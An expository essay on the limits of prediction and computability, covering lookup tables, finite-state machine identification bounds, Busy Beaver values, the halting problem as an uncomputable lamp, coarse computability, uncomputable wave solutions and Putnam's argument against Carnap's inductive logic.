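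Penrose had anticipated the objection. He wrote that a computer might happen to produce the right statements, but that this does not explain how one decides which statements are true. Maudlin and Aaronson both found this reply unsatisfactory, and it is unsatisfactory as a defence of a claim about outward behaviour. But an agent modelling the world faces the same question, because it must decide what comes next and the existence of a correct table does not help it decide.

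The best-known table of this sort comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines a team that lists every conversation two people could type in an hour, and keeps those in which one party's remarks are all sensible. A simple machine stores the list. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine always replies sensibly, but Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

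No one could build the machine. Block estimates that an hour's test would involve about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than there are particles in the universe, but replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, finds the table even harder to imagine. Even if each remark is limited to 500 characters and consists mostly of common words, there are about 10³⁶⁷ possibilities for a single turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any atom.

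Aaronson suggests that Penrose could have fallen back on the claim that no program much smaller than the table would work. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for that claim, and today's chat programs, which fit on ordinary computers, are strong evidence against it.

Block also considers the objection that his machine works only up to a fixed length of test. He answers that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. He accepts that people might have no such limit if they had unlimited memory and never died or got bored, but notes that this describes the mechanisms inside people and not just their behaviour. He also suggests that if human memory held only two hundred years of talk, a machine could run through a thousand-year loop of conversation without its partner noticing.

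### Where the entries come from

Philosophers still disagree about what Block's machine proves. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that we should judge it unintelligent by its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. For an agent facing an unknown world, where the replies come from matters more. Block says that if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it and put it in.

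McDermott describes two ways to produce the table. Either somebody would have to imagine how Aunt Bertha would respond in every possible conversation, or a program that modelled her mind could work out the replies, and an automatic procedure could convert that program into a table. McDermott argues from the second that the table might be as intelligent as the program it came from. In both cases, something other than the table has to work out the replies before the conversation starts. Similarly, whoever fills in Yudkowsky's multiplication table must already have a way to multiply.

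Nobody can complete the table for an unknown world. If an agent will live for a million steps, some table with a million entries reproduces its whole life, so that life is computable. But after a thousand steps, the agent can fill in only a thousand entries, and the other 999,000 are what it wants to predict.

Aaronson draws a similar distinction for numbers. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The next prime is just as definite, and a program that is easy to write would eventually find it, but nobody would say it was known. The agent is worse off because it has no program that is sure to produce the rest of its table.

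If we consider only finite histories, methods are trivially computable too. There are finitely many histories of up to a million steps, so a table could list the best prediction after each one, by any standard of "best". Such a table is a computable method. The objection is therefore right that computability doesn't limit what can happen, or what an agent can do, within a fixed lifetime. But knowing that such a table exists doesn't help the agent work out its entries.

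This is also why infinite behaviour functions help us think about agents that will die. A finite program cannot store a separate answer for every history of every length, so to be right about all of them it has to get most of its answers from a rule. An agent might find such a rule before it has seen all the cases.

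## A machine with a known number of states

If a modeller knows that its world is a machine with at most *n* internal states, a finite record can determine everything the machine will ever do. Without any limit on the mechanism, a record doesn't determine the next step.

In the simplest case, the agent can only watch a lamp controlled by a machine with *n* states. The machine's current state determines whether the lamp is lit and which state comes next. Within *n* steps, the machine must return to a state it has already been in, and from then on it repeats itself. The agent can't directly see when this happens, because it sees only the lamp, which may look the same in many states.

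### Agreement for 2*n* − 1 steps

Suppose two machines have at most *n* states each. If their first 2*n* − 1 observations agree, all their later observations agree too.

To prove this, we pool the states of both machines, at most 2*n* in total, and sort them into groups. At stage 1, two states share a group if the lamp looks the same in both. At stage *k*, they share a group if a machine starting from either would show the same first *k* observations.

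Groups can split from one stage to the next, but they never merge. Two states share a group at stage *k* + 1 exactly when the lamp looks the same in both and their next states share a group at stage *k*. So if stages *k* and *k* + 1 have the same groups, this rule produces those groups at every later stage too, and no more splits occur.

If stage 1 has only one group, the lamp always looks the same and the machines agree forever. Otherwise stage 1 has at least two groups, and each later stage adds at least one until the splitting ends. There can't be more than 2*n* groups, so the splitting must end by stage 2*n* − 1. If the two starting states are still in the same group then, no later stage will separate them.

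Suppose *n* = 3. Machine A repeats lit, lit, dark, cycling through states A1, A2 and A3. Machine B is lit once and then alternates between lit and dark, passing through B1, B2 and B3 and then returning to B2.

| Steps compared | Groups of states |
|---|---|
| 1 | {A1, A2, B1, B2}, {A3, B3} |
| 2 | {A1, B1}, {A2, B2}, {A3, B3} |
| 3 | {A1, B1}, {A2, B2}, {A3}, {B3} |
| 4 | {A1, B1}, {A2}, {B2}, {A3}, {B3} |
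| 5 | {A1}, {B1}, {A2}, {B2}, {A3}, {B3} |

Both machines begin with lit, lit, dark, lit. At step five, A is lit and B is dark. Four observations are therefore too few for three-state machines, and by the theorem, five are enough. The bound can't be improved for larger *n* either. If one machine repeats *n* − 1 lit steps and a dark one, and the other has a single lit step before repeating *n* − 2 lit steps and a dark one, they first differ at step 2*n* − 1.

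There are 32 possible records of five steps. Three-state machines can produce only 18 of them, each with exactly one continuation. No record can confirm an assumed bound on the number of states, but any of the other 14 records would refute a bound of three. For example, four lit steps followed by a dark one need at least five states.

The agent can compute the continuation by listing the machines with at most *n* states, discarding those that disagree with the record, and predicting with any that remain.

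The agent doesn't even need to know *n* if it always uses the smallest machine that fits its observations. If the world has *n* states, then after 2*n* − 1 observations the smallest fitting machine has at most *n* states and has matched the world for 2*n* − 1 steps, so it will match the world forever. The agent needs *n* only to know when it has reached that point.

### Black boxes with buttons

The proof also works for machines with inputs, if each stage compares the responses to every sequence of actions. Two machines with at most *n* states that respond alike to every sequence of 2*n* − 1 actions will respond alike to all longer ones. With three states and two actions, this means testing 32 sequences of five actions. Each sequence must start from the machine's initial state, so the experimenter needs either a way to reset the machine or 32 identical copies.

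A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a box with two buttons and a light. After an hour of tests, one button seems to turn the light on and the other to turn it off. A larger machine would have behaved the same way unless somebody pressed the "on" button four times in a row. The lecturer says that testing can never be conclusive without a bound on the number of states. With a bound *K* and a reset, the lecturer recommends trying every sequence of *K* inputs, because this visits every state. These sequences are a little too short, because machines A and B still look identical after three moves have taken them through all their states. Sequences of 2*K* − 1 inputs are enough.

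Edward Moore studied such boxes in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His experimenter can press buttons and watch the output but can't look inside. Moore distinguished simple experiments, which use one copy of the machine, from multiple experiments, which use several copies that start in the same state. Neither kind can identify a machine without a known limit on its number of states.

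He also found something that a simple experiment can't determine even when the experimenter knows exactly how the machine works. His example has four states:

| State | Lamp | Next state after pressing | Next state after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dark | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | dark | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | dark | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | lit | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the experimenter sees a dark lamp and wants to know which state the box is in. If the first action is to press, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4, and no later test can distinguish them. If the first action is to wait, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3. No experiment on a single box can therefore establish that it started in state 1. Moore compared this limit to the uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics. With two copies of the box, the experimenter can find the starting state by pressing on the first and waiting on the second.

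### One life without restarts

An agent in the world has only one copy of the machine and cannot reset it. What it can still learn depends on whether it wants to predict the machine's future behaviour or identify the whole machine.

A known bound on the number of states is enough for the agent to learn to predict the future. The agent lists every machine with at most *n* states that fits its history, together with the state each would be in now. If two candidates disagree about the future, some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 actions will show the difference. The agent carries out that sequence and eliminates at least one candidate. The list is finite, so eventually all the remaining candidates agree about every response to every future action. For a lamp box with three states and two actions, there are 6⁶ = 46,656 machines to begin with, so the agent needs at most 46,655 rounds of up to five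 actions.

An agent may be unable to learn the whole machine. Suppose that pressing at step one locks the box into one set of states and waiting locks it into another. An agent that presses will never test the second set. Moore avoided this problem by considering only machines in which every state can be reached from every other. He proved that if the number of states is known, a single long enough experiment identifies such a machine, apart from differences that no experiment could show.

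In other machines, the tests can do harm. If the candidates differ on which of two buttons is a trap, the agent may find out by pressing the trap. It then knows its whole future, but it may be too late to make much use of that knowledge.

Learning can also be slow. A combination lock with ten states can stay dark until the agent performs the right sequence of ten actions, each either a press or a wait. There are 1,024 possible codes and each step can complete at most one code, so an unlucky agent needs more than a thousand steps. Each additional state doubles the number of codes.

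It is also unclear where an agent would get a bound for the actual world. Hibbard's limit of 10¹²⁰ bits for the observable universe allows 2 to the power of 10¹²⁰ states, and nobody could watch for twice that many steps. There may be no bound at all. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) consider a finite agent that runs as part of a larger computation capable of running any program. They prove that this agent is in the same position as one interacting with a world of infinitely many states. The result depends on the larger computation having unlimited memory, which Hibbard would deny.

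A finite record can be enough to model some linear systems, even though they have infinitely many states. The state of a linear system is a list of *n* real numbers, and each new state and output is a fixed weighted sum of the current state and input. Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2005), in *A note on persistency of excitation*, proved what engineers now call the fundamental lemma. Under certain conditions, every stretch of *L* steps that the system could produce is a sum of multiples of the *L*-step stretches in a single record. The system must be linear, with rules that don't change over time, and controllable, meaning that inputs can steer it from any state to any other. The inputs must vary enough that no weighted sum of *L* + *n* successive inputs, with fixed weights that aren't all zero, stays zero throughout the record. One also needs to know *n* or an upper bound on it, and the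 measurements must be exact, since the results reviewed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Data-Driven Modeling and Control* (2020) hold exactly only without noise. With *m* inputs, the record needs at least (*n* + *L*)(*m* + 1) − 1 steps. For *n* = 3, *L* = 4 and one input, this is 13 steps, and four-step stretches are enough to determine the system's laws. Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025), in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, proved that no weaker condition on the inputs works for every controllable system. For a particular record, Camlibel and Rapisarda (2024), in *Beyond the fundamental lemma*, give weaker conditions that also take account of the outputs.

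### Turing machines with at most *k* states

A Turing machine has finitely many states in its table of rules, but its tape is unlimited, so the machine and tape together can be in infinitely many conditions. We can treat it as a world by starting it on a blank tape and having it print a 0 or a 1 at every step for the agent to observe.

If the tape uses two symbols, the table for *k* states has 2*k* entries. Each entry specifies a symbol to write, a direction to move, a digit to print and a next state, which gives 8*k* possibilities. So there are (8*k*)^(2*k*) such machines, or about 1.5 × 10²⁰ for six states. Dobrev's worlds of complexity *k* are finite in number for the same reason.

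Any two of these machines either print the same digits forever or first differ at some step. There are finitely many pairs, so there is a latest step, *D*(*k*), at which some pair first differs. Two machines with at most *k* states that agree for *D*(*k*) steps will therefore agree forever, just as ordinary machines do after 2*n* − 1 steps.

But no program can compute *D*(*k*) for every *k*, or even a function that is always at least as large. We can prove this by converting any Turing machine *p* that starts on a blank tape into a machine *W*. *W* prints 0 at every step until *p* would halt, then enters an extra state and prints 1 forever. *W* therefore prints the same digits as a machine that always prints 0 unless *p* halts, in which case the two differ at the next step.

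Suppose some program could compute a function *B* with *B*(*k*) ≥ *D*(*k*) for every *k*. We could then find out whether *p* halts by counting the states of *W*, calling that number *k*, and running *W* for *B*(*k*) steps. If *W* printed a 1, then *p* has halted. If *W* printed only 0s, its output has matched the all-0 machine's for at least *D*(*k*) steps, so it will match forever and *p* will never halt. This procedure would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no program can compute such a *B*.

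The numbers get large very quickly. In 1962 Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver function *S*(*k*), the largest number of steps that a *k*-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take on a blank tape before halting. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that *S*(5) = 47,176,870. Converting the machine that runs for this many steps into a world, as above, gives a six-state machine that prints 47,176,870 zeros before its first 1. *D*(6) is therefore at least 47,176,871, whereas 11 observations are enough for an ordinary machine with six states.

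An ordinary machine with seven states needs 13 observations, while *D*(7) is larger than *S*(6). According to the bbchallenge page *BB(6)*, *S*(6) is more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. The bound is a tower of tens whose height is itself a tower of tens, and the height of that second tower is a tower of more than eight tens.

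People can still find some of these values by proof. Blanchard and colleagues had to settle whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and 13 of them needed individual proofs. For six states, bbchallenge listed 608 undecided machines on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once.

Larger machines can encode well-known mathematical questions. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. The corresponding world prints 0 until the machine finds a counterexample. If the hypothesis is true, the world prints 0 forever. A proof could establish this, but no record that anyone could collect would show it. Another machine, with 748 states, halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other, so if those axioms are consistent, they can't prove the value of *S*(748).

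### Which assumption does the work

The worlds in this proof all behave simply. If *p* halts after *t* steps, *W* prints *t* zeros and then only ones, which an ordinary machine with *t* + 1 states could also do. The difficulty is that we cannot compute a limit on *t* from the number of states in a Turing machine.

A limit on the tape would give us a maximum number of states. With *s* cells of tape, a *k*-state machine can be in at most *k* × *s* × 2^*s* conditions, and we can treat each condition as a state of an ordinary machine. For six states and 100 cells, we can calculate that about 1.5 × 10³³ observations would be enough to determine the machine's future behaviour, though that is far too many to collect.

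Assuming only that the world is computable gives us less than either limit, because computable worlds that fit the same record can still differ at the next step. The fundamental lemma doesn't require a linear system to be computable. The weights in the system's rules can be uncomputable real numbers, although measuring such a system exactly would then take infinitely many digits. So a limit on the world's complexity lets a finite record determine its infinite behaviour, and computability doesn't supply a usable limit.

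A limit on program size helps even when *D*(*k*) is unknown. Suppose an agent knows that its world is one of the six-state printing machines. At each step it predicts the digit that most of the remaining candidates would print. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of them, so the agent can make at most 67 wrong predictions over the infinite future, although it can't tell in general when it has made the last one.

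## A box that answers the halting problem

An agent watching a six-state printing machine makes at most 67 mistakes, because one of its finitely many candidates is correct. We can also describe a lamp that the agent can only watch, and that no program predicts correctly at every step. We number all the programs that take a number as input. At step *n*, the lamp is lit if program *n* eventually halts when given *n* as its input, and dark if it runs forever.

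Suppose some program computed this lamp's behaviour. We could then use it to write another program, *D*, that takes a number *n*, halts if the lamp is dark at step *n*, and runs forever if the lamp is lit. *D* has a number in the list, *d*. Given *d* as input, *D* halts exactly when the lamp is dark at step *d*. But by definition, the lamp is dark at step *d* exactly when *D* does not halt on *d*. This is a contradiction, so no program computes the lamp's behaviour.

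Every computable model of the lamp is therefore wrong somewhere, and in fact infinitely often. Kelly and Schulte (1995) explain why in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*. If a model made only finitely many errors, we could fix them with a table of corrections and would then have a program for the lamp, but no such program exists.

Even a computable method that sees all the earlier observations before each prediction will never stop making mistakes about the lamp. Suppose one made its last mistake at step 1,000. We could store the first 1,000 observations and run the method from there, feeding it its own predictions as if they were observations. Those predictions would all be correct, so we would have a program for the lamp, and no such program exists.

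### Guesses that settle

A program can still approximate the lamp's behaviour in stages. At stage *s*, it runs each program for *s* steps and guesses "lit" if that program has halted and "dark" if it hasn't. Suppose program 1 halts after 3 steps, program 2 never halts, and program 3 halts after 5,000 steps.

| Stage | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dark | dark | dark |
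| 10 | lit | dark | dark |
| 10,000 | lit | dark | lit |

Each guess changes at most once, so each is eventually right. A guess of "lit" is certain, but a guess of "dark" might still change. A function is *limit-computable* if a program can guess its values in this way, revising each guess only finitely many times before settling on the correct value. The program does not signal when it has made the last revision.

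The growing lookup tables described earlier also converged to a behaviour function, but if that function was uncomputable, no single program could produce all the tables. Here one program produces every stage, but no program can calculate, for each *n*, a stage by which the guess about program *n* is final. If one could, we could compute the lamp's behaviour by running the guesses up to that stage.

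The functions that programs can approach in this way are exactly those that a program could compute if it could look up the halting lamp's state at any chosen step. This result is the logician Joseph Shoenfield's limit lemma.

To see why, suppose we have a program whose guesses settle. To find its final guess for some value, we ask whether the guess ever changes after stage 1. A program that searches for a change halts exactly when there is one, so we can read the answer from the lamp's state at some step. If the guess does change, we ask the same question about stage 2, then stage 3, and so on until the answer is no. The guess at that stage is the final one.

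In the other direction, suppose a program consults the lamp. At stage *s*, we run it for *s* steps and give it the stage-*s* guesses instead of the lamp's real states. The program consults the lamp only finitely many times to compute any one value. Once the guesses it uses for that value have settled and *s* is large enough for it to finish, it gives the right value.

Some functions are not even limit-computable. Kelly and Schulte's example is whether program *n* halts on every possible input. No program can make guesses about this that settle on the right answer for every *n*. In fact, most behaviour functions are not limit-computable, because each limit-computable function needs a program to produce the guesses, and there are only countably many programs.

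Kelly (2003), in *Uncomputability*, recommends treating uncomputable problems the way many people already treat induction, as inquiries that converge to the truth without a sign that they have reached it. Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, applies a similar standard to the universe. He calls a universe formally describable if some program can write out its whole history while changing each bit only finitely many times. He assumes that ours is describable and acknowledges that such assumptions are a strong bias, since most possible histories are not describable.

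The halting lamp is describable in Schmidhuber's sense, but this is of little use to a predictor, which has to make each prediction before the lamp shows the answer. It can first run program *n* for *n* steps, or for 2ⁿ steps, but any such rule is a computable model and will be wrong infinitely often. If program *n* halts a billion steps after the predictor stops running it, the lamp will already have shown the answer.

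Proofs can settle some cases that running a program cannot. The previous section mentioned a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude, which would mean that this machine never halts. A predictor that searched for such proofs as well as running the programs would probably make fewer errors, but it would still be a program, so it would make infinitely many errors.

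### How often a computable model is wrong

A model can make infinitely many errors and still be wrong very rarely. Suppose a second lamp shows the same answers as the first, but only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and is dark at all other steps. This lamp is also uncomputable, because a program for it would give the answers for the original lamp. But the model "always dark" can be wrong only at powers of 2. There are 20 of those in the first million steps, so the model is right at least 99.998% of the time over those steps, and its success rate approaches 100% as the steps continue.

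A predictor could also give even odds at powers of 2 and be certain of "dark" everywhere else. Its total log loss would be 20 bits after a million steps and 30 bits after a billion. A predictor that knew every answer would have zero loss, so the first predictor's regret grows without limit, but extremely slowly.

Computable models do much worse on an *algorithmically random* sequence, which is one that passes every test of randomness a program can carry out. Endless flips of a fair coin produce such a sequence with probability 1. *Asymptotic Density and the Theory of Computability* (2016) explains why every computable model is right exactly half the time in the long run on such a sequence, no better than a model that always predicts "dark". If we mark each of a model's predictions as right or wrong, the sequence of marks is also random, because a program can use the model to convert the marks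 back into the original sequence. In a random sequence of marks, half are "right" in the long run.

*Asymptotic Density and Computably Enumerable Sets* (2013) calls a sequence *coarsely computable* if some computable sequence differs from it only at a set of steps with density zero. This means that the share of the first *N* steps at which the two differ approaches zero as *N* grows. The lamp that shows its answers only at powers of 2 is coarsely computable, but a random sequence is not.

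The *coarse computability bound* measures how close other sequences come. It is the highest long-run success rate that computable models can reach or get as close to as we like, where a model's long-run success rate is the lowest rate to which it keeps returning. The bound is 1 for the powers-of-2 lamp and 1/2 for a random sequence. According to the 2016 survey, it can have any value above 0 and up to 1. Values below 1/2 are possible even though, at any time, either "always lit" or "always dark" has been right for at least half of the steps. The lead can keep passing from one to the other, so both can keep returning to success rates below 1/2.

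For the original halting lamp, the bound can depend on how we number the programs. If we gave the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to all the programs we care about, and the other numbers to copies of a program that never halts, the lamp would be coarsely computable. For other numberings, *Asymptotic density and the coarse computability bound* (2015) shows that the bound is 1 if the share of programs that halt approaches a limit.

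Suppose the limit is 60% and we accept an error rate of 1%. Some computable set contains only programs that halt and makes up more than 59% of all programs. A model that predicts "lit" for programs in this set and "dark" for all others is never wrong when it predicts "lit", and in the long run it wrongly predicts "dark" for fewer than 1% of programs. A lower error rate may require a different model, and there may be no single model whose error rate approaches zero.

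Computable models can have a high error rate even on a limit-computable sequence. The binary digits of Chaitin's constant are limit-computable, so a program can eventually get each digit right by revising its guesses. But the digits are also algorithmically random, so every computable model predicts only half of them correctly in the long run.

### Could anyone find out?

No finite record can show that a world is uncomputable. Shapiro (2000), in *physical computability*, makes this point about a machine claimed to solve the halting problem. But finite data cannot verify a universal law of physics either, so we might ask only that a scientist eventually settle on the right answer.

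Glymour and Kelly (1990), in *Why you'll never know whether Roger Penrose is a computer*, applied this weaker standard to Penrose, who had argued that conscious thinking is not algorithmic (Penrose, 1990). They imagine a scientist who keeps observing Penrose's behaviour and guesses after each observation whether Penrose is algorithmic. The scientist succeeds if the guesses are all correct from some point on, even if the scientist never knows that this point has come. Glymour and Kelly report a proof that no scientist, even one not limited to computable methods, can succeed for every possible pattern of behaviour.

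The proof uses a general theorem, but we can show the result directly with a lamp. Suppose a scientist always settled on the right answer. We keep the lamp dark until the scientist guesses "computable", which must happen eventually because a lamp that stays dark forever is computable. We then show the halting answers until the scientist guesses "uncomputable", which must also happen because a finite stretch of darkness followed by all the halting answers is uncomputable. We then go back to darkness and repeat. The scientist never settles on an answer for the resulting sequence, which contradicts our assumption.

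An ideal inquirer with a complete list of the computable behaviours can do half of the task. The inquirer starts with the first behaviour on the list that fits the record and guesses "computable" as long as it keeps fitting. Whenever an observation rules that behaviour out, the inquirer guesses "uncomputable" once and moves to the next one that fits. If the world is computable, the inquirer eventually reaches a correct behaviour and guesses "computable" from then on. If the world is uncomputable, the inquirer guesses "uncomputable" infinitely often, though perhaps never twice in a row. Kelly and Schulte call this *verification in the limit*.

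No similar method can settle on "uncomputable" whenever that is true. If one could, we could combine it with the inquirer's method to answer the whole question, which we have just seen is impossible.

A computable inquirer cannot do even the first half. No program can produce the list, and computable methods that don't use the list fail too. Any record could have come from an uncomputable world, so some continuation of it would make the inquirer guess something other than "computable". A program can search for such a continuation, add it to the record and search again. This produces a computable sequence on which the inquirer never settles on "computable".

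Kelly's *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996) extends this approach to hypotheses in general. Kelly asks whether any method would converge to the truth on every sequence of data that the inquirer's assumptions allow. Suppes (1998), in *Review of The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, called the book's thesis extravagant because it would replace probability with computability as the central concept of scientific inquiry.

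Probability makes the problem easier because failures on sequences with a total probability of zero don't count. Suppose an inquirer gives a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that a fair coin controls the lamp, and divides the other 1/2 among all computable sequences, favouring those with short programs. If the lamp follows a computable sequence, the inquirer will become practically certain that it does. If a coin controls the lamp, the inquirer will almost surely become certain of that.

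But the same inquirer would wrongly become more and more confident that the powers-of-2 lamp was computable. A short program with a table of 20 answers reproduces the lamp's first million steps, whereas a coin would have had one chance in 2^1,000,000 of doing so. The method works only if the inquirer has given some probability to the right kind of uncomputable world.

### Testing one particular box

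A scientist might instead test a specific hypothesis, such as that a given lamp lights up for exactly the programs that halt. The obvious test is to run the programs and compare the results with the lamp. If the lamp is dark for a program that halts, the scientist will eventually find the error. But if it is lit for a program that runs forever, running the program will never reveal the error.

In *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis*, Leshem proves that no computable procedure can reliably test whether a box produces a given uncomputable sequence of bits. A reliable test would always eventually accept the hypothesis if it is true and eventually reject it if it is false.

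Kelly and Schulte's proof of a similar result shows why. Suppose a program settles on "yes" for exactly one sequence, and gives only that answer after the sequence's first 1,000 observations. We can use it to compute the sequence:

1. Store the first 1,000 observations in a table.
2. List every way the lamp could behave for the next *m* steps.
3. Cross out the continuations for which the program has answered "no" since step 1,000.
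4. Increase *m* until all the remaining continuations agree about the next observation.

This works because every wrong continuation is eventually ruled out. If one survived for every *m*, the surviving branches would contain an infinite path, since there are only two possible observations at each step. That path would be a second sequence for which the program settled on "yes". So the original sequence must be computable.

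The proof fails if there are infinitely many possible observations at each step. Suppose a display replaces the lamp and shows how many steps each program takes to halt, or "never". If the display shows 5,000, the scientist can run the program for 5,000 steps and check. If it shows "never", the scientist can keep running the program and will discover the error if the program halts. The scientist can eventually find any mistake in the display this way, so a computer can refute a false hypothesis about the display even though no computer could predict what it will show.

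Kelly and Schulte prove that this is possible even for some predictions that no formula of arithmetic can define. But a real display can show only a limited number of digits at a time. If it shows a long number one digit after another, the digits could continue forever, and the scientist would never have a complete number to check. Realistic instruments therefore return us to the case of finitely many possible observations.

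### Waves and other physical candidates

Direct observation can't show that a world is uncomputable, so the evidence would have to come from a physical theory we accept for other reasons. The best-known candidate involves waves. In 1981, the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave can begin in a computable state and later be uncomputable.

They used the standard equation for waves in three dimensions,

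∂²*u*/∂*t*² = ∂²*u*/∂*x*² + ∂²*u*/∂*y*² + ∂²*u*/∂*z*²,

where *u* is the strength of the wave at a given place and time. Suppose the wave starts at rest and its initial strength, *f*(*r*), depends only on the distance *r* from a central point. The effects of the wave at distance 1 all reach the centre together at time 1, and the strength there is then *f*(1) + *f*′(1). The second term is the slope of *f* at distance 1.

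A function can be computable even if its slope is not. Adding a ripple one millionth high and one millionth wide changes a function's slope by about 1 but hardly changes its height. We can run all the programs in parallel and, whenever program *n* halts, add a ripple to *f* whose slope at distance 1 is 2⁻ⁿ. We make each new ripple much narrower than the one before.

A program can calculate the height of *f* to any precision, because the later ripples are too low to matter. But it can't ignore them when calculating the slope. Even if program 3 halts only after a trillion steps, its ripple adds 1/8 to the slope. The total slope is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all the programs that halt, and its *n*th binary digit is 1 exactly when program *n* halts. The strength of the wave at one place and time therefore contains every answer that the halting lamp would show. *On Measurement and Computation* (2011)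 describes a construction based on a number like this sum.

The same paper reports a stronger theorem from 1997. For any bounded region of space and time, some computable initial state produces a wave that is not computable near any point in the region. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (2022) gives another version, in which the wave's strength at the centre at time 2π is uncomputable.

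Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong developed the main reply in *Is wave propagation computable or can wave computers beat the Turing machine?* (2002). They argue that the result depends on what we know about the initial state. A program given only the initial heights may be unable to compute the wave, but one also given the initial slopes can compute it.

This fits a general criterion of Pour-El and Richards, which *Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* sets out. Under certain technical conditions, a linear process turns every computable input into a computable output exactly when it is *bounded*, meaning there is a fixed limit on how much it can magnify an input. Waves have no such limit if we measure the input only by its height, because a ripple one millionth high can produce a wave of strength 1 at the centre. There is a limit if we also measure the input's slope.

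The reply is a convincing objection to building a halting box out of waves. Even if all the quantities were computable, an experimenter who had measured the initial heights to within a millionth could not predict the strength at the centre to within 1. The construction also needs infinitely many ripples, most of them far narrower than an atom. To read the answers for the first 100 programs, the experimenter would have to measure the wave to about one part in 10³⁰.

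Penrose's candidate is a theory that does not exist yet. It would fill what he thinks is a fundamental gap in physics between the quantum theory of small things, such as atoms, and the classical theory of large ones, such as cricket balls. He expects it to be noncomputational. In *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak contrast his view with that of the logician Robin Gandy, who argued that a Turing machine can compute anything that a deterministic mechanical assembly of discrete parts can. Gandy's argument does not cover systems that are continuous or involve chance.

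Chance is a more familiar candidate for a source of uncomputable behaviour. If quantum measurements are like fair coin flips, an endless series of them will almost surely be uncomputable. Schmidhuber points out that quantum physics does not rule out a short program generating what looks like noise. If the flips are random, a modeller who assumes computable probabilities loses nothing, because 50/50 odds are computable and no prediction could be better.

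According to *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025), discussion of the physical Church-Turing thesis has recently shifted from whether a physical system could compute something no Turing machine can to whether we could ever confirm that one did.

*Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) treats the thesis as the default hypothesis in physics and computer science. If the thesis is true, a halting lamp is impossible, because no physical system can display the halting answers, either as a pattern in space or as a light that flashes on and off. The paper also uses the thesis to derive four limits on how quickly or slowly any physical process can grow or decline.

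The Busy Beaver function sets the limit on growth. If a physical quantity always stayed above that function, we could solve the halting problem by measuring the quantity, so the thesis rules it out. But we couldn't confirm such growth by measurement, because for any finite list of measurements, some computable function is larger than every value in the list.

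## A sequence built to defeat its predictor

No program can predict the halting lamp, but that might be because the lamp is itself uncomputable. Requiring a computable method still limits what we can predict even when we know that the world follows some program and only have to find out which, because every computable predictor has a computable sequence that it never learns to predict.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published this argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a project to define how strongly any body of evidence confirms any hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, sets out two conditions that Putnam thought such a definition should meet. First, if the observations follow a computable pattern, the probability that the next one will fit the pattern should approach 1. Second, the probabilities should be computable, because they would otherwise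 be "of no use to anybody". Putnam proved that no definition can meet both conditions.

### Choosing the less likely observation

Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. For any computable predictor of whether a lamp will be lit (1) or dark (0), it constructs a sequence of lamp states. Before each step, we compute the probabilities the predictor gives to 1 and 0, and choose an outcome whose probability is at most 1/2. The predictor's probability for the chosen outcome therefore never rises above 1/2, so it cannot approach 1. The sequence is computable because a program can run the predictor and make these choices.

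Laplace's rule of succession is a simple predictor to try this on. If *k* of the first *n* observations were 1s, the rule gives a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next observation is a 1. When 0 and 1 are equally probable under the rule, we let the lamp show a 1.

| Step | Record so far | Probability of 1 | Lamp shows | Loss (bits) | Total loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
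| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.58 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 1.32 | 4.91 |
| 5 | 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 | 5.91 |
| 6 | 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 1.22 | 7.13 |

The lamp alternates forever, and Laplace's rule loses at least 1 bit at every step. After 1,000 steps it has lost about 1,005 bits, slightly more than the 1,000 bits lost by a predictor that always gives even odds. A predictor that expects alternation from the start loses nothing, so the regret of Laplace's rule relative to that predictor grows without limit.

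Laplace's rule works well for a coin with an unknown bias, but it ignores the order of the observations, so it can't detect even this simple pattern. We could add a check for alternation, but the improved predictor would still be a program, so it would have its own opposing sequence, probably one that is harder to describe.

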